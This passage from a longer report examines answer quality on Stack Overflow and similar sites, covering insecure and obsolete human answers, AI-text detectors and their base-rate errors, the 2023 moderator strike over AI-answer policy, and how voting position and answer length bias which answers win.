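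Many of the faults involved connections to a server. An app should check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. In 156 snippets, an empty function replaced that check, so the app would accept any certificate. An asker stuck on a certificate error might well accept such an answer because the error would disappear, but an attacker on the network could then pose as the server.

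Fischer and colleagues then searched 1.3 million Android apps and found matches for security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Code from questions turned up in 15.2% of the apps and code from answers in only 3.1%, so the total mostly reflects questions. People often post code they already have when they ask for help, so some of the code in questions may have reached both the app and the site from somewhere else.

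Meldrum and colleagues found far fewer security problems. Their checking program reported security violations in 59 (0.7%) of the 8,010 Java snippets that compiled. Part of the difference must come from the choice of code, since most Java questions don't involve security and Fischer and colleagues looked only at code that seemed to. The two teams also checked for different faults. So *h* can vary widely by subject, and it may be lowest where a fault doesn't show when the asker tries the code.

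Older figures may not hold for later years either. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six of these security studies on newer data from the site. The two on misuse of cryptography in Java, including the Android study, gave much the same results. The results of the other four changed significantly. One of these had found 11,748 C and C++ snippets with security weaknesses in data from December 2018. In data from June 2022 there were 30,254, an increase of 158%, while the number of snippets of at least five lines grew by 30%.

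Some of that increase may come from a newer version of the checking program, and the repeat study also had to select its C and C++ code slightly differently. But ChatGPT can't have caused any of it, because the data end five months before its release.

### Answers that were out of date on arrival

An answer can also become wrong when the software changes. Stack Overflow has no system for reporting bugs in code snippets, as *SOTorrent* (2018) notes, so readers who spot a problem mostly say so in a comment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched the comments for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that readers had apparently called obsolete. A manual check suggested that about three quarters of them were obsolete.

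In 58% of the cases, the comment about outdated advice came within 24 hours of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when its author posted it. One author recommended a superseded function, and someone pointed this out two minutes later. A quick look at the current documentation would have caught many of these mistakes, so they are a fair example of low-effort answering.

However, the 52,177 answers were only about 0.2% of the 23 million that Stack Overflow then held. The true share is certainly higher, because the sample leaves out answers that went out of date without anyone commenting. The 58% is probably too high for the same reason, if people read and comment on new answers more than on old ones.

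Zhang, Wang and colleagues also measured obsolescence without relying on comments. Internet standards come in numbered documents called RFCs, and newer documents often replace older ones. Of 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, half referred to one that had since been replaced. In the sample of obsolete answers the researchers checked by hand, 64% still worked for people with older software. Many RFCs define protocols, which are rules for exchanging data, and none of the sampled answers about outdated protocols still worked.

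### People who answered for the points

In 2016, the Slovak researchers Ivan Srba and Maria Bielikova examined a common complaint among Stack Overflow users that poor content was growing because of "noobs", "help vampires" who ask endlessly and give nothing back, and "reputation collectors" who answer whatever will earn points. Their analysis of the site's content and users supported the complaint. Motherboard, a technology news site, cited the study in reporting that the share of active users, defined as those who posted an average of one question and one answer a month, had fallen from 15% to 5%.

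Only the last of these groups consists mainly of people who write answers, so the study is at least as much about weak questions as weak answers. But the incentive to write weak answers was well known. Meldrum and colleagues cite earlier research in which wanting to gain reputation led people to answer without much thought for quality, or to pick popular and easy questions.

People also answered very fast. *Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis* (2014) cites a finding that more than 92% of Stack Overflow's questions got an answer, in a median time of 11 minutes. That time, which includes the wait for somebody to notice the question, is enough to test a one-line fix but hardly enough to reproduce a complicated bug.

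### The case that nothing new is happening

Defenders of model-written answers can draw heavily on this record. Stack Overflow always published untested guesses and left readers to sort them out, and some of its answers were insecure or obsolete from the start. Programmers still found the site extremely useful, and they knew they had to be careful. A 2019 post on Stack Overflow's own blog passed on researchers' advice to check that copied code suits the new program, and their warning that any site with code examples has the same problem.

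On this view, a chatbot's answers are no different from those of a careless human contributor, and by 2026 they are probably better informed than those of someone rushing to answer in 11 minutes. If they are right as often as human answers, they don't lower the average, and readers can vote down the wrong ones as they always have. Removing answers because a chatbot wrote them would therefore discard good answers to solve a problem the site has had since 2008.

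This argument is convincing about the errors themselves. Human answers already had all the faults that people complain about in model-written ones, and the fair comparison is with real sites, where volunteers didn't test everything.

The argument that voting and editing fix faulty answers is much less convincing. If accepted and upvoted posts were no more reliable than others, voting wasn't catching these faults even when people wrote all the answers. Editing wasn't dependable either. *Does Editing Improve Answer Quality on Stack Overflow?* (2025) found that 53% of edits made an answer more relevant to its question, but 38% made it less relevant and a fifth introduced new security problems. So the site's quality must have depended heavily on what people chose to post, which chatbots have changed.

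### What a chatbot changes

The moderators complained that a model's wrong answers look good. Wrong human answers can look good too, though less often. Clumsy writing may well have helped readers spot many human answers from people who hadn't understood the question. But an empty certificate check looks as neat as a real one, and readers evidently missed many human faults like it. The studies from before ChatGPT didn't measure how often bad writing alerted readers to a bad answer. Judging answers by their writing was also unfair to experts who wrote poor English. Writing quality is an even weaker guide to whether a chatbot's answer is right, and Kabir and colleagues found with their 12 programmers that even readers who suspect a model can miss its errors.

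Someone who worked out a solution can also answer follow-up questions, such as why it has a particular line, and can fix it when a reader objects. The person who recommended the superseded function did update their answer, but users updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers in the hand-checked sample. One user quoted in the study didn't want to keep reworking old answers in a field they might have left. A person who pastes from a chatbot can paste the reader's objection back into it and may get a good reply. They can't tell whether the reply is good, but often neither could someone who had guessed.

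Shared mistakes are harder to judge. Human errors spread too, mostly by copying. According to the security company Sophos, *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019) traced 69 vulnerable snippets into 2,859 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A chatbot can give many people the same mistake without any of them copying from each other, which could mislead readers who treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

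Suppose every answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. If two people work independently, both will be wrong only about 6% of the time, and even then probably in different ways, so a reader has good reason to trust two answers that match. If both people pasted the same reply from the same chatbot, both will be wrong 25% of the time, and the match adds no evidence that the answer is right. Real people aren't fully independent, because they learn from the same tutorials, and two users of one chatbot may get different replies. The difference is again one of degree, but it could be large where most posters use the same few models.

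The bigger change is in how much effort and knowledge a detailed answer requires. Anyone could always post "try reinstalling it" in ten seconds, but writing a page of explanation with code that fitted the asker's problem took time and some knowledge of the subject. Even someone who copied another answer had to find one that fitted. A detailed answer was therefore some evidence that its author knew the subject, even if they hadn't tested it. Chatbots let people post such answers on subjects they know nothing about, so although untested answers aren't new, detail is now weaker evidence of knowledge.

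The difference in volume between human and AI answers also matters, although it is strictly one of degree. In Jallow and Bugiel's data, 12,845 people had posted the 30,254 weak C and C++ snippets, an average of between two and three each over nearly 14 years. Some posted far more, but all of them had to type their answers, and most could answer only in the languages they knew. Someone who pastes from a chatbot has neither limit, and the number of careful readers doesn't rise to match. Even if a model is wrong no more often than people are, readers of a site that receives ten times as many answers have ten times as many mistakes to find.

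## How many posted answers are model-written, and can moderators tell?

People rarely disclose that a chatbot wrote the answer they posted, so every estimate of how common these answers are depends on guessing where the text came from. Estimates for Stack Exchange in the months after ChatGPT's release are a few percent of all answers. One estimate for Quora in 2024 is 39%.

### Early estimates for Stack Exchange

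Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, ran a detector over about 230,000 answers from 30 November 2022 to 8 April 2023. The detector gave each answer a likelihood of being model-written, and the researchers counted those above 90%. That was 3.6% of the answers. (The paper is mainly about what bans did to the sites.)

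The company behind Stack Overflow made its own estimate from saved drafts, without analysing the text of answers. The site saves drafts automatically while people type, so someone who pastes in a finished answer usually leaves fewer drafts than someone who writes it there. In *GPT on the platform* (2023), Philippe, the company's vice-president of community, explained that staff compared the number of answers with many drafts with the number with few. By this measure, chatbots wrote about 700 answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of the total, but only 70 to 100 a week by June.

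Those figures imply about 28,000 answers a week on Stack Overflow alone, or roughly 500,000 over the period Ma, He and colleagues studied. Their 230,000 answers therefore can't include all the answers posted on Stack Overflow in that period, and the two estimates cover largely different sites.

The draft measure can't identify individual answers, and it only works if people who paste answers keep the same habits. Users replying to the company's post thought those habits had probably changed, which would mean some of the fall wasn't real. One commenter reported that a single user had posted 14 obvious ChatGPT answers in the past hour, about as many as the company thought the whole site received in a day.

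### How detectors work

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, divide detectors into two kinds. One kind runs a text through a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because model-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. The other kind is trained on many texts of known origin until it can classify new ones.

Sun and colleagues tested 14 detectors on the same collection of texts. Those that measured predictability classified between 62% and 73% of the texts correctly, and the best of the trained programs classified 98% correctly.

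Either way, the result is a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Raising it means accusing fewer human writers but missing more model-written answers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a site has 10,000 answers, of which 360 (3.6%) are model-written, and a detector catches 90% of the model-written answers but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would correctly flag 324 answers and wrongly flag 482 of the 9,640 human answers, so only about 40% of its 806 flags would be right.

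This is the base-rate problem. The detector wrongly flags only a small share of human answers, but there are so many human answers that a moderator who deleted everything the detector flagged would delete more human answers than model-written ones.

The same problem affects the 3.6% estimate, because that is the share of answers the detector flagged. The invented detector flagged 8.1% of the answers on a site where only 3.6% were model-written. If *f* is the share flagged, *c* the share of model-written answers the detector catches and *w* the share of human answers it wrongly flags, the true share is (*f* − *w*) ÷ (*c* − *w*). With *f* at 3.6%, different error rates give very different results:

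| Model-written answers caught | Human answers wrongly flagged | True model-written share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.3% |

The paper's main text gives no false-positive rate, so it isn't clear which row is closest. The rate must have been below 3.6%, or the detector would have flagged more answers than it did. Stack Exchange staff found a higher rate, about one in 13 (8%), when they tested a detector from the website HuggingFace on 500 answers from before ChatGPT, using the same 90% cut-off. But they may have used a different detector from Ma, He and colleagues, and they tested only answers of at least 400 characters.

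Ma, He and colleagues have some evidence that their detector was picking up model-written answers. The detected rate was similar at first on sites that later banned these answers and sites that didn't. After the bans, it fell sharply on the sites that had them and rose slightly on the others. False positives alone wouldn't normally produce that pattern. But moderators on the sites with bans also used detectors to decide what to remove. If they deleted human answers that resembled a chatbot's, the detected rate would fall too.

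The estimate is also likely to be low because the public data don't contain the text of deleted answers. It covers the answers readers could still find on the sites, which matter for average quality, but moderators had to deal with more.

### Quora, Reddit and the problem of polishing

Sun and colleagues ran their best detector on 245,131 Quora answers and 982,440 Reddit comments. On Quora, the share it flagged as AI-written rose from 2.06% in January 2022 to 38.95% in October 2024. On Reddit, it rose from 1.31% to 2.45% by July 2024.

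They also found that the detector wrongly flagged 1.36% of human text on Quora and 1.70% on Reddit. Correcting for these errors hardly changes the Quora figure. The Reddit figure falls to about 0.8%, assuming the detector catches 98% of model-written comments. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), another study of Reddit, cites an earlier estimate of about 2.5%, but that is the same result, not a second measurement.

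The Quora figure is too high to be mostly false positives of the kind the researchers measured, but chatbots may not have written 39% of the answers. The researchers trained the detector partly on human posts that a model had polished, so it could flag an answer from someone who solved a problem and asked a chatbot to fix their English. It's debatable whether such an answer is "mainly" model-written, and the chatbot's edits don't mean that the solution is untested.

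Machine-generated text is also hard to detect in short Reddit comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts and comments from 2024–25 got almost the same detector scores as those from 2021–22. For comments, this is weak evidence that machine-generated text didn't increase, because the detector didn't reliably recognise it there. None of these studies covers Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site.

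### Looking for traces across a whole site

Researchers can also look for changes across many answers without deciding who wrote each one. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, the words appeared about 14% more often than their earlier trend predicted. As a check, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and no list rose more than about 7%.

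The rise was uneven across sites. Liu divided the sites into thirds by how often people edited answers soon after posting them. Relative to ordinary words on the same sites, use of the 56 words rose about 29% in the third with the least editing and didn't change in the third with the most. This is possibly because people who return to improve their answers are less inclined to paste from a chatbot, but Liu couldn't observe who used one.

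Before ChatGPT, only 5.6% of answers contained any of the words, so a 14% rise would add less than one answer in a hundred. The rise is good evidence that something changed on some sites, but it isn't enough to estimate what share of answers models wrote, because a model can write an answer without using any of the words, and a person can pick them up from reading chatbots.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) uses another method. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 Stack Overflow questions and measured how similar in meaning its answers were to the ones users posted. They treat greater similarity as consistent with AI help, but not as proof of it. Two correct answers to a simple question will often be alike whoever wrote them.

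### A detector made for Stack Overflow

In *SOGPTSpotter*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses the question as well as the posted answer. It has a language model answer the question, then classifies the posted answer as model-written if the two score as similar enough.

The researchers trained and tested the program on 6,000 questions. Each question had a human answer from before ChatGPT and two answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, one of them a reference answer. The program learned to place the two model-written answers close together and the human one further away. The researchers kept 600 of the questions for the final test, which gave them 600 human answers and 600 model-written ones to test.

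The table compares SOGPTSpotter with other detectors on that test. The last column follows from the paper's published rates.

| Detector | Accuracy | Model-written answers caught | Human answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOGPTSpotter | 97.7% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.9% | 97.5% | 5.8% |
| BERT | 94.6% | 95.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 6.8% |
| GLTR | 92.6% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
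| GPTZero | 80.3% | 75.0% | 14.5% |
| DetectGPT | 79.8% | 81.8% | 22.2% |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2, which are general language models, for the task on the same data. GPTZero and DetectGPT had no such training, so they were at a disadvantage.

SOGPTSpotter's 1.3% false-positive rate is a big improvement, but half of the answers in its test were model-written. On the site with 10,000 answers, 3.6% of them model-written, it would flag about 477 answers, and roughly 129 of those would be by human writers. The human answers in the test were also unusually good. Askers had accepted all of them, each had more than five upvotes, and their writers had over 1,000 reputation points. Newcomers are the people most likely to be accused, and the test shows little about how often the detector would wrongly flag their answers.

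The researchers then tried it on 50,000 answers posted to Stack Overflow between November 2022 and April 2024, and it flagged 146. They picked 50 of these, replaced each answer's text with a note saying it was AI-generated and might be misleading, and submitted the edits for approval. Reviewers accepted 47, and those posts were removed. Two of the three rejected edits were to very short answers, and the third was to an answer that was mostly code.

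Ma, Chen and colleagues count this as a 94% success rate in the real world. But the reviewers had already read that the text was AI-generated, and nobody independently established who wrote it. A better test would have mixed in answers known to be written by people, without telling the reviewers which were which.

The count of 146 flags is also oddly low. At the error rate from the laboratory test, 50,000 answers should have produced about 650 false flags if humans had written them all. The detector was evidently much less likely to flag human answers in ordinary posts, and it may also have missed many model-written ones. The field test didn't check the unflagged answers, so we can't tell how many it missed.

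### The company's case in 2023

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately instructed moderators to stop acting on suspected AI use. The resulting conflict was largely about detecting AI use.

Its main reason was that users were being wrongly accused. Staff had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT, and the detectors attributed 32% of those posts to GPT. Requiring two detectors to agree reduced the figure to 12%, which was still too high. Accepting a flag from either detector raised it to around 50%.

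According to the instruction, that last number meant that half of all flagged posts could be human. This is the base-rate mistake again, and it made the company's case look weaker than it was. If a method flags half of all human posts on a site where 3.6% of posts are model-written, more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

Stack Exchange was also worried about bias. It cited research in which detectors attributed 45% to 80% of non-native speakers' English writing to GPT. On its own sites, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for GPT use as expected from their participation, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. Staff thought the detectors had probably caused these differences. But one commenter pointed out that the comparison is only valid if people in every country use chatbots equally often. They may not, because people who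 struggle with English have more reason to use one.

The only evidence of AI use that moderators could still accept was an author's voluntary admission, which included obvious leftovers in the text, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cut-off. Moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor answers, as long as AI use wasn't the stated reason.

The company published a shorter, milder version the next day. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) quotes this version, in which the company asked for a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending a user. The moderators couldn't publicly discuss the stricter text, which the company didn't release until late July.

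In June, Philippe added an argument about suspensions. Before the ban, about 0.4% of people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards, 6.6% were. If each suspended user had posted just three chatbot answers, Stack Overflow should have been getting at least 330 such answers a week. The draft measure showed fewer than 100, so the company inferred that moderators were suspending many innocent people.

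### The moderators' case

The most popular reply to Stack Exchange's post asked why anyone should trust the draft measure over the moderators. It said that moderators knew detectors were inaccurate and didn't rely on them. They considered the writing style, how often someone posted and what else was known about the account. They had offered to take a blind test on posts of known origin, but the company had declined.

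The number of suspensions doesn't show who was right. The draft measure was a coarse estimate, and if it was too low by a factor of four, the gap disappears. The company also didn't report in its post how many of the suspended users had new accounts. Losing an established expert is very different from blocking someone who just signed up to paste answers, but both count as the suspension of a frequent answerer.

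Judging an account by several answers instead of one can greatly reduce the number of mistakes, but it helps less when the detector tends to misjudge the same people. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag all three of a person's answers about once in 8,000 times. One commenter therefore proposed testing answers in sets of three. The errors aren't independent, however, and Stack Exchange had warned that a person wrongly flagged once may well be wrongly flagged again, because their writing style stays the same. If someone's ordinary English triggers the detector half the time, it will flag all three of their answers one time in eight.

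Human judgement isn't clearly safer. *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, cites earlier research in which people couldn't reliably recognise AI-generated text and used flawed rules of thumb. Experienced moderators who can see an account's history should do better, and the proposed blind test would have measured whether they do.

Stack Overflow's moderators also said that staff had contacted them about only three appeals over AI suspensions. In one, the user admitted using ChatGPT. In another, the staff member agreed that the posts came from ChatGPT, and in the third, that the user probably wasn't writing each answer specifically for the question. But it later emerged that staff had been instructed internally to almost never contact moderators about their decisions, so the moderators might not have heard about their mistakes. The company said it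 couldn't substantiate "many" of the suspensions but gave no number.

Other users thought the policy would be wrong even if the company's figures were right. kaya3 compared detectors to rapid Covid tests, which miss many infections but are still useful. The comparison addresses the complaint that a strict cut-off misses too much, but not the complaint about false accusations. kaya3 also argued that 70 to 100 answers a week would accumulate if nobody removed them. That would be roughly 3,600 to 5,200 over a year.

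TylerH suggested that moderators keep deleting such answers but suspend people only for a second or third offence. This compromise would have addressed much of the company's concern about losing users while keeping the ban, but a wrongly accused person would still have lost an answer.

### Strike and settlement

Moderators announced their strike on 5 June. According to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), 125 of them signed a letter saying, among other things, that they wouldn't close posts or handle flags. The number of questions closed on Stack Overflow dropped noticeably, and flags piled up. On the Mathematics site, more than 500 were waiting after about four weeks.

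Besides detection, another reason was how the company treated its community. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* reports on a study of more than 2,000 messages and interviews with 14 community members, who described years of frustration with a company that made important decisions without consulting them. A particularly bad example was a secret instruction that changed what moderators could enforce.

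Under the agreement of 2 August, moderators could again remove an answer if it had one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. They would normally warn users first and suspend only those who continued, which is close to what TylerH had proposed. If staff questioned a decision, the moderator had to be able to name the signs behind it. The company also agreed to contact moderators about doubtful cases, to give them at least seven business days to comment on new network-wide rules, and to stop requiring action against users under secret policies.

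Stack Exchange formally withdrew the May instruction and called it "obviously flawed". Philippe apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The two sides settled without resolving the central question of how well moderators could recognise AI-generated text, but the company's researchers began preparing a test of it.

Keeping the lists of accepted signs secret makes the signs harder for posters to avoid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how often they appear in human writing. The signs will also change as the models do, as one user noted when the policy came out, so moderators have to keep testing them.

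## Why do votes and volunteer review let weak answers through?

If moderators can't reliably tell who wrote an answer, a site depends on its readers to judge the content. The older studies of insecure and misused code suggest that readers missed many problems even when people wrote all the answers. Most of the research on why readers miss them is also from before ChatGPT, and it measures which answers win votes, not whether those answers are right.

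### Checking takes longer than writing

Suppose a site's volunteers can check 100 answers a day and people post 80, all written by humans. The volunteers can check every one. If people also start posting 60 model-written answers a day, 40 answers go unchecked each day, and after 30 days the backlog is 1,200. If the volunteers check answers in the order they arrive, a new one then waits 12 days. If they pick at random, about 23 of the 40 answers they miss each day are human-written, whereas before they checked all the human-written answers.

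The backlog would also remain for a while if the model-written answers stopped. The volunteers would again have 20 spare checks a day, so they would need 60 days to clear the 1,200.

But this site can take 20 extra answers a day without a backlog. Stack Exchange estimated that chatbots wrote 2.5% of answers in early 2023, which would add only about two a day to the original 80. On Quora, a detector flagged 39% of answers. If it were right and people wrote as much as before, that share would add 51 answers a day here, and 31 would go unchecked. So the argument from backlogs holds only if there is a surge, like the thousands of answers that Stack Overflow's moderators reported in ChatGPT's first days, or if a site's volunteers were already near their limit.

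The extra answers may also take longer to check. If each one takes twice as long as a human answer, ten a day would use up the spare time.

Software engineers call the general problem "generation-verification asymmetry". *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) defines it as the effort of producing one more contribution falling faster than the effort of assessing one. Better models may not fix this. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible texts, while somebody still has to check each one separately. That paper is about scientific claims, which are harder to check than six lines of Python. Also, if a model were right often enough, readers could reasonably check less.

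Published figures for how long it takes to check an answer on a question-and-answer site are hard to find. The Purdue researchers spent 216 hours labelling 517 ChatGPT answers, or about 25 minutes each, but they examined every sentence, which ordinary voters don't do.

Most of the direct evidence comes from code review, where volunteers or colleagues read a proposed change before it goes into a program. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with a reason and evidence of testing, and had a person behind it who would reply to questions. Otherwise, the reviewer has to supply the missing explanation and testing. Someone who pastes an untested answer on Stack Overflow leaves readers with much the same job.

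The measured differences are smaller than the complaints suggest. Rahman and colleagues report that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. That increase is modest, but it doesn't show how long each round took or how many more changes there were to review.

Individual cases can be much worse. *Do we need a policy on AI-generated content* is a discussion gisle opened on Drupal.org, where volunteers develop software for running websites. One participant, catch, described spending more than an hour on a proposed change before discovering that a model had written all of it and no person had reviewed it, which the poster hadn't mentioned.

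Real question-and-answer sites don't have the orderly queue of the invented example. Any backlog would mostly be answers that no knowledgeable reader had looked at, and you couldn't tell this from their scores of about zero.

Many readers seem to assume that someone else checks the answers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that community members depended heavily on unpaid moderators and expected them to be mainly responsible for verifying the origin and quality of posts. But moderators often don't consider it their job to deal with errors. On Drupal.org, a moderator called gisle removes posts that are obviously wrong or off-topic but leaves up bad posts made with good intentions, partly out of worry about censorship. Stack Overflow moderators normally leave wrong answers to the voters. If the voters assume that moderators have already checked an answer, a subtle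 error can stay up without anyone having decided to keep it.

### The first answer gets a head start

Stack Overflow's users have complained for years about the "fastest gun in the West" problem. The first answer collects votes while it is the only one, those votes keep it at the top, and a better answer posted later never catches up.

Jon Ericson, who worked for Stack Exchange, tried to measure this in *How big is the fastest gun in the west bias* (2014). He took questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score, and subtracted the second answer's score from the first's. When the second answer came one to five minutes after the first, the first scored 0.43 higher on average. The gap was 0.35 for questions with no more than a thousand views, regardless of the delay. Every site he looked at had a gap, and by far the largest was 4.1 on Skeptics, where people examine doubtful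 claims.

Ericson concluded that the bias was real but that a better answer could usually overcome a half-vote disadvantage. The average gap over all delays was 0.47 votes, barely more than for answers a few minutes apart, though he had expected late answers to do much worse.

His method assumes that first and second answers are equally good, and he admitted that they may not be, since good programmers may also read and type faster. In *Building Reputation in StackOverflow*, Bosu, Corley and colleagues (2013) used data from 2012 to identify 2,040 experts by the badges they had earned in particular subjects. Their median answer time was 12 minutes, compared with 24 for everyone who answered. So part of the first answer's lead may have come from its quality. Leaving out answers with negative scores also makes speed look more rewarding than it was, because it removes hasty answers that readers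 voted down.

Bosu and colleagues also put the probability that an asker accepts the first answer at 0.44. Many questions have only one answer, and accepting it does not show a preference for speed, so figures like this do not prove the problem, although people often quote them as if they did.

A change to Stack Overflow gives better evidence that an answer's position affects its votes. Until August 2009, when two answers had the same score, the site put the older one first; after that, it put them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes from before and after the change and found that the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first.

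That maximum comes from pages with many answers. On pages with about 15, the older answer got roughly 45% of the two answers' combined votes when it came first, and 35% when the order was random. The effect was smaller on pages with fewer answers, which are much more common. An earlier study of the same change, by Oktay and colleagues, combined all the data and found no significant effect.

*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) used data from the English, Super User and Mathematics sites to try to separate the effects of an answer's position, early votes and quality on its later votes. A simple comparison can't separate them, because a good answer earns early votes, a high position and later votes. The researchers therefore used differences in when answers arrived, which alter their early votes and position, to estimate how each of those two affects later votes. They found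 that ordinary statistical methods had understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and overstated the effect of early votes.

This works only if arrival time doesn't affect later votes in any other way. It would if, for example, people who answer late read the earlier answers and improved on them. The researchers adjusted for each answerer's reputation, but nobody can fully test the assumption.

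Suppose someone posts a wrong answer two minutes after the question and a reader votes it up. A correct answer arrives after 20 minutes, from someone who reproduced the bug before answering. It starts in second place with zero votes. The next few voters may fix the order if the page is busy, but a quiet page may get no more votes, leaving the wrong answer on top for years.

Chatbots make this race easier to win, because pasting an answer takes only a minute or two. More importantly, the people who used to win were often experts, so speed and quality went together to some extent. Now anyone can answer quickly on any subject, but none of these studies has measured how that affects scores.

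### What voters go by when they can't test

Voters who can't easily test an answer may judge it by its length, tidy layout and confident tone. Readers of the Aviation site, for example, can't easily test an explanation of how a wing generates lift, and a neat but wrong one may appeal to many enthusiasts. An answer about a Python script is easier to test because readers can run the code, though many don't.

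There is fairly good evidence that an answer's length influences votes and acceptances. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) analysed both on 250 Stack Exchange communities from 2009 to 2014. For each vote or acceptance, they recorded what the answers on the page looked like just beforehand, then estimated which features best predicted which answer the voter or asker chose.

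Two of the strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its "word share", meaning its share of the words in all the answers to that question. A 300-word answer has a word share of 75% beside two 50-word answers, but only 20% beside two 600-word answers. The number of words itself had a slightly negative effect, so voters chose answers that were long compared with the others on the page, rather than long answers in general.

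A long answer may be long because it explains more, and Burghardt and colleagues couldn't fully separate this from the effect of taking up more of the screen. But they point out that position and word share predicted votes better as the number of answers grew, as one would expect if people skim when there is too much to read. People who vote late, when a page already has many answers, may also be less careful than those who vote early.

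The 2019 experiment helps with this because the researchers, not the voters, decided how many answers each person saw. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to choose the most correct answer to each of ten questions from Stack Exchange's site for English learners. Some workers saw the answers in random order with no scores. Others saw them ranked from highest to lowest by randomly generated scores.

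With two answers and fake scores, workers chose the top answer 58% of the time. With eight, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time. Since the order had nothing to do with quality, both figures should have been close to 50% if the workers had judged only the text. With two answers and no scores, workers slightly preferred the second, which the researchers couldn't explain. The workers earned 50 cents for about nine minutes' work and didn't need the answer, so they probably took less care than someone with a broken program.

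Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also noticed that when a page on a non-technical site had two answers, real voters favoured the top one about as much as the workers did. They took this as a sign that position often matters more than quality. But the match could be a coincidence. On real sites, answers reach the top because earlier readers liked them, so later voters may favour them because they are better.

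If extra answers make voters skim, a batch of pasted AI answers can do harm even when none of them reaches the top, because voters have more to read and may judge the human answers less carefully.

Burghardt and colleagues also found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although acceptance doesn't change the text. Askers relied on an answer's position and word share even more than voters did. If a beginner accepts the longest answer, it can therefore gain votes from people who assume the beginner tested it.

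The evidence that layout and a confident tone influence votes is much weaker. In a preprint of the same study, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) found that neither readability nor the number of links made much difference to votes. Their readability score is based on the length of words and sentences, so it doesn't measure the effect of headings, clean code blocks or a confident tone. A confident tone may be one reason the 12 programmers in the Purdue study missed errors in ChatGPT's answers, but they weren't voting on a real site.

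People who sign up to paste chatbot answers are at a disadvantage with voters because new accounts have no gold badges, the rarest kind. *Quantifying Voter Biases* found that gold badges had a larger effect on votes than the answerer's reputation score, which had only a small one. New accounts can still gain votes with long answers, since chatbots tend to write a lot and can do so on any question.

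### How a question drops off the unanswered list

Stack Exchange sites have a page that lists unanswered questions, which some experts use to find questions to answer. Stack Overflow's *The Horror of No Answer* (2010) explains that a question counts as unanswered until one of its answers has an upvote, however many answers it has. The company chose this strict rule because it didn't consider a question answered until another person had looked at an answer and approved of it.

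According to *Why do we have so many unaswered questions in Drupal*, a thread on the discussion site of Drupal Answers, a question counts as unanswered if no answer has a score above zero and the asker hasn't accepted one. The two descriptions differ only slightly. Under the second, a downvote that brings an answer's score back to zero returns the question to the list.

The rule gives some protection against pasted answers. A wrong answer leaves the question on the list if nobody votes for it, but a single upvote is enough to remove the question. In the 2012 data, 21% of Stack Overflow's questions had at least one answer but none with an upvote, so many questions stayed on the list despite having answers.

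The 2010 post also announced a separate tab for questions with no answers, because their number had grown by half in three months. This tab offers no such protection, since any answer removes a question from it immediately, even if nobody has read the answer. The same post introduced a badge for posting the first answer to a question more than 30 days old, provided the answer reaches a score of two. The badge was meant to reward experts who take on neglected questions, but it also gives people a reason to work through the tab with a chatbot.

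It isn't clear how much a question loses when it leaves the list of unanswered questions. In *Unanswered questions*, a thread on the question site of the software company Splunk, one regular recalled reading dozens of unanswered questions and voting on their answers so as not to see them again. That person did use the list to find questions to work on. The account also suggests that some people vote partly to clear the list, which makes their votes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Another participant replied that people still find these questions through search and by browsing. Nobody in these discussions had counted how many good answers came from people using the list.

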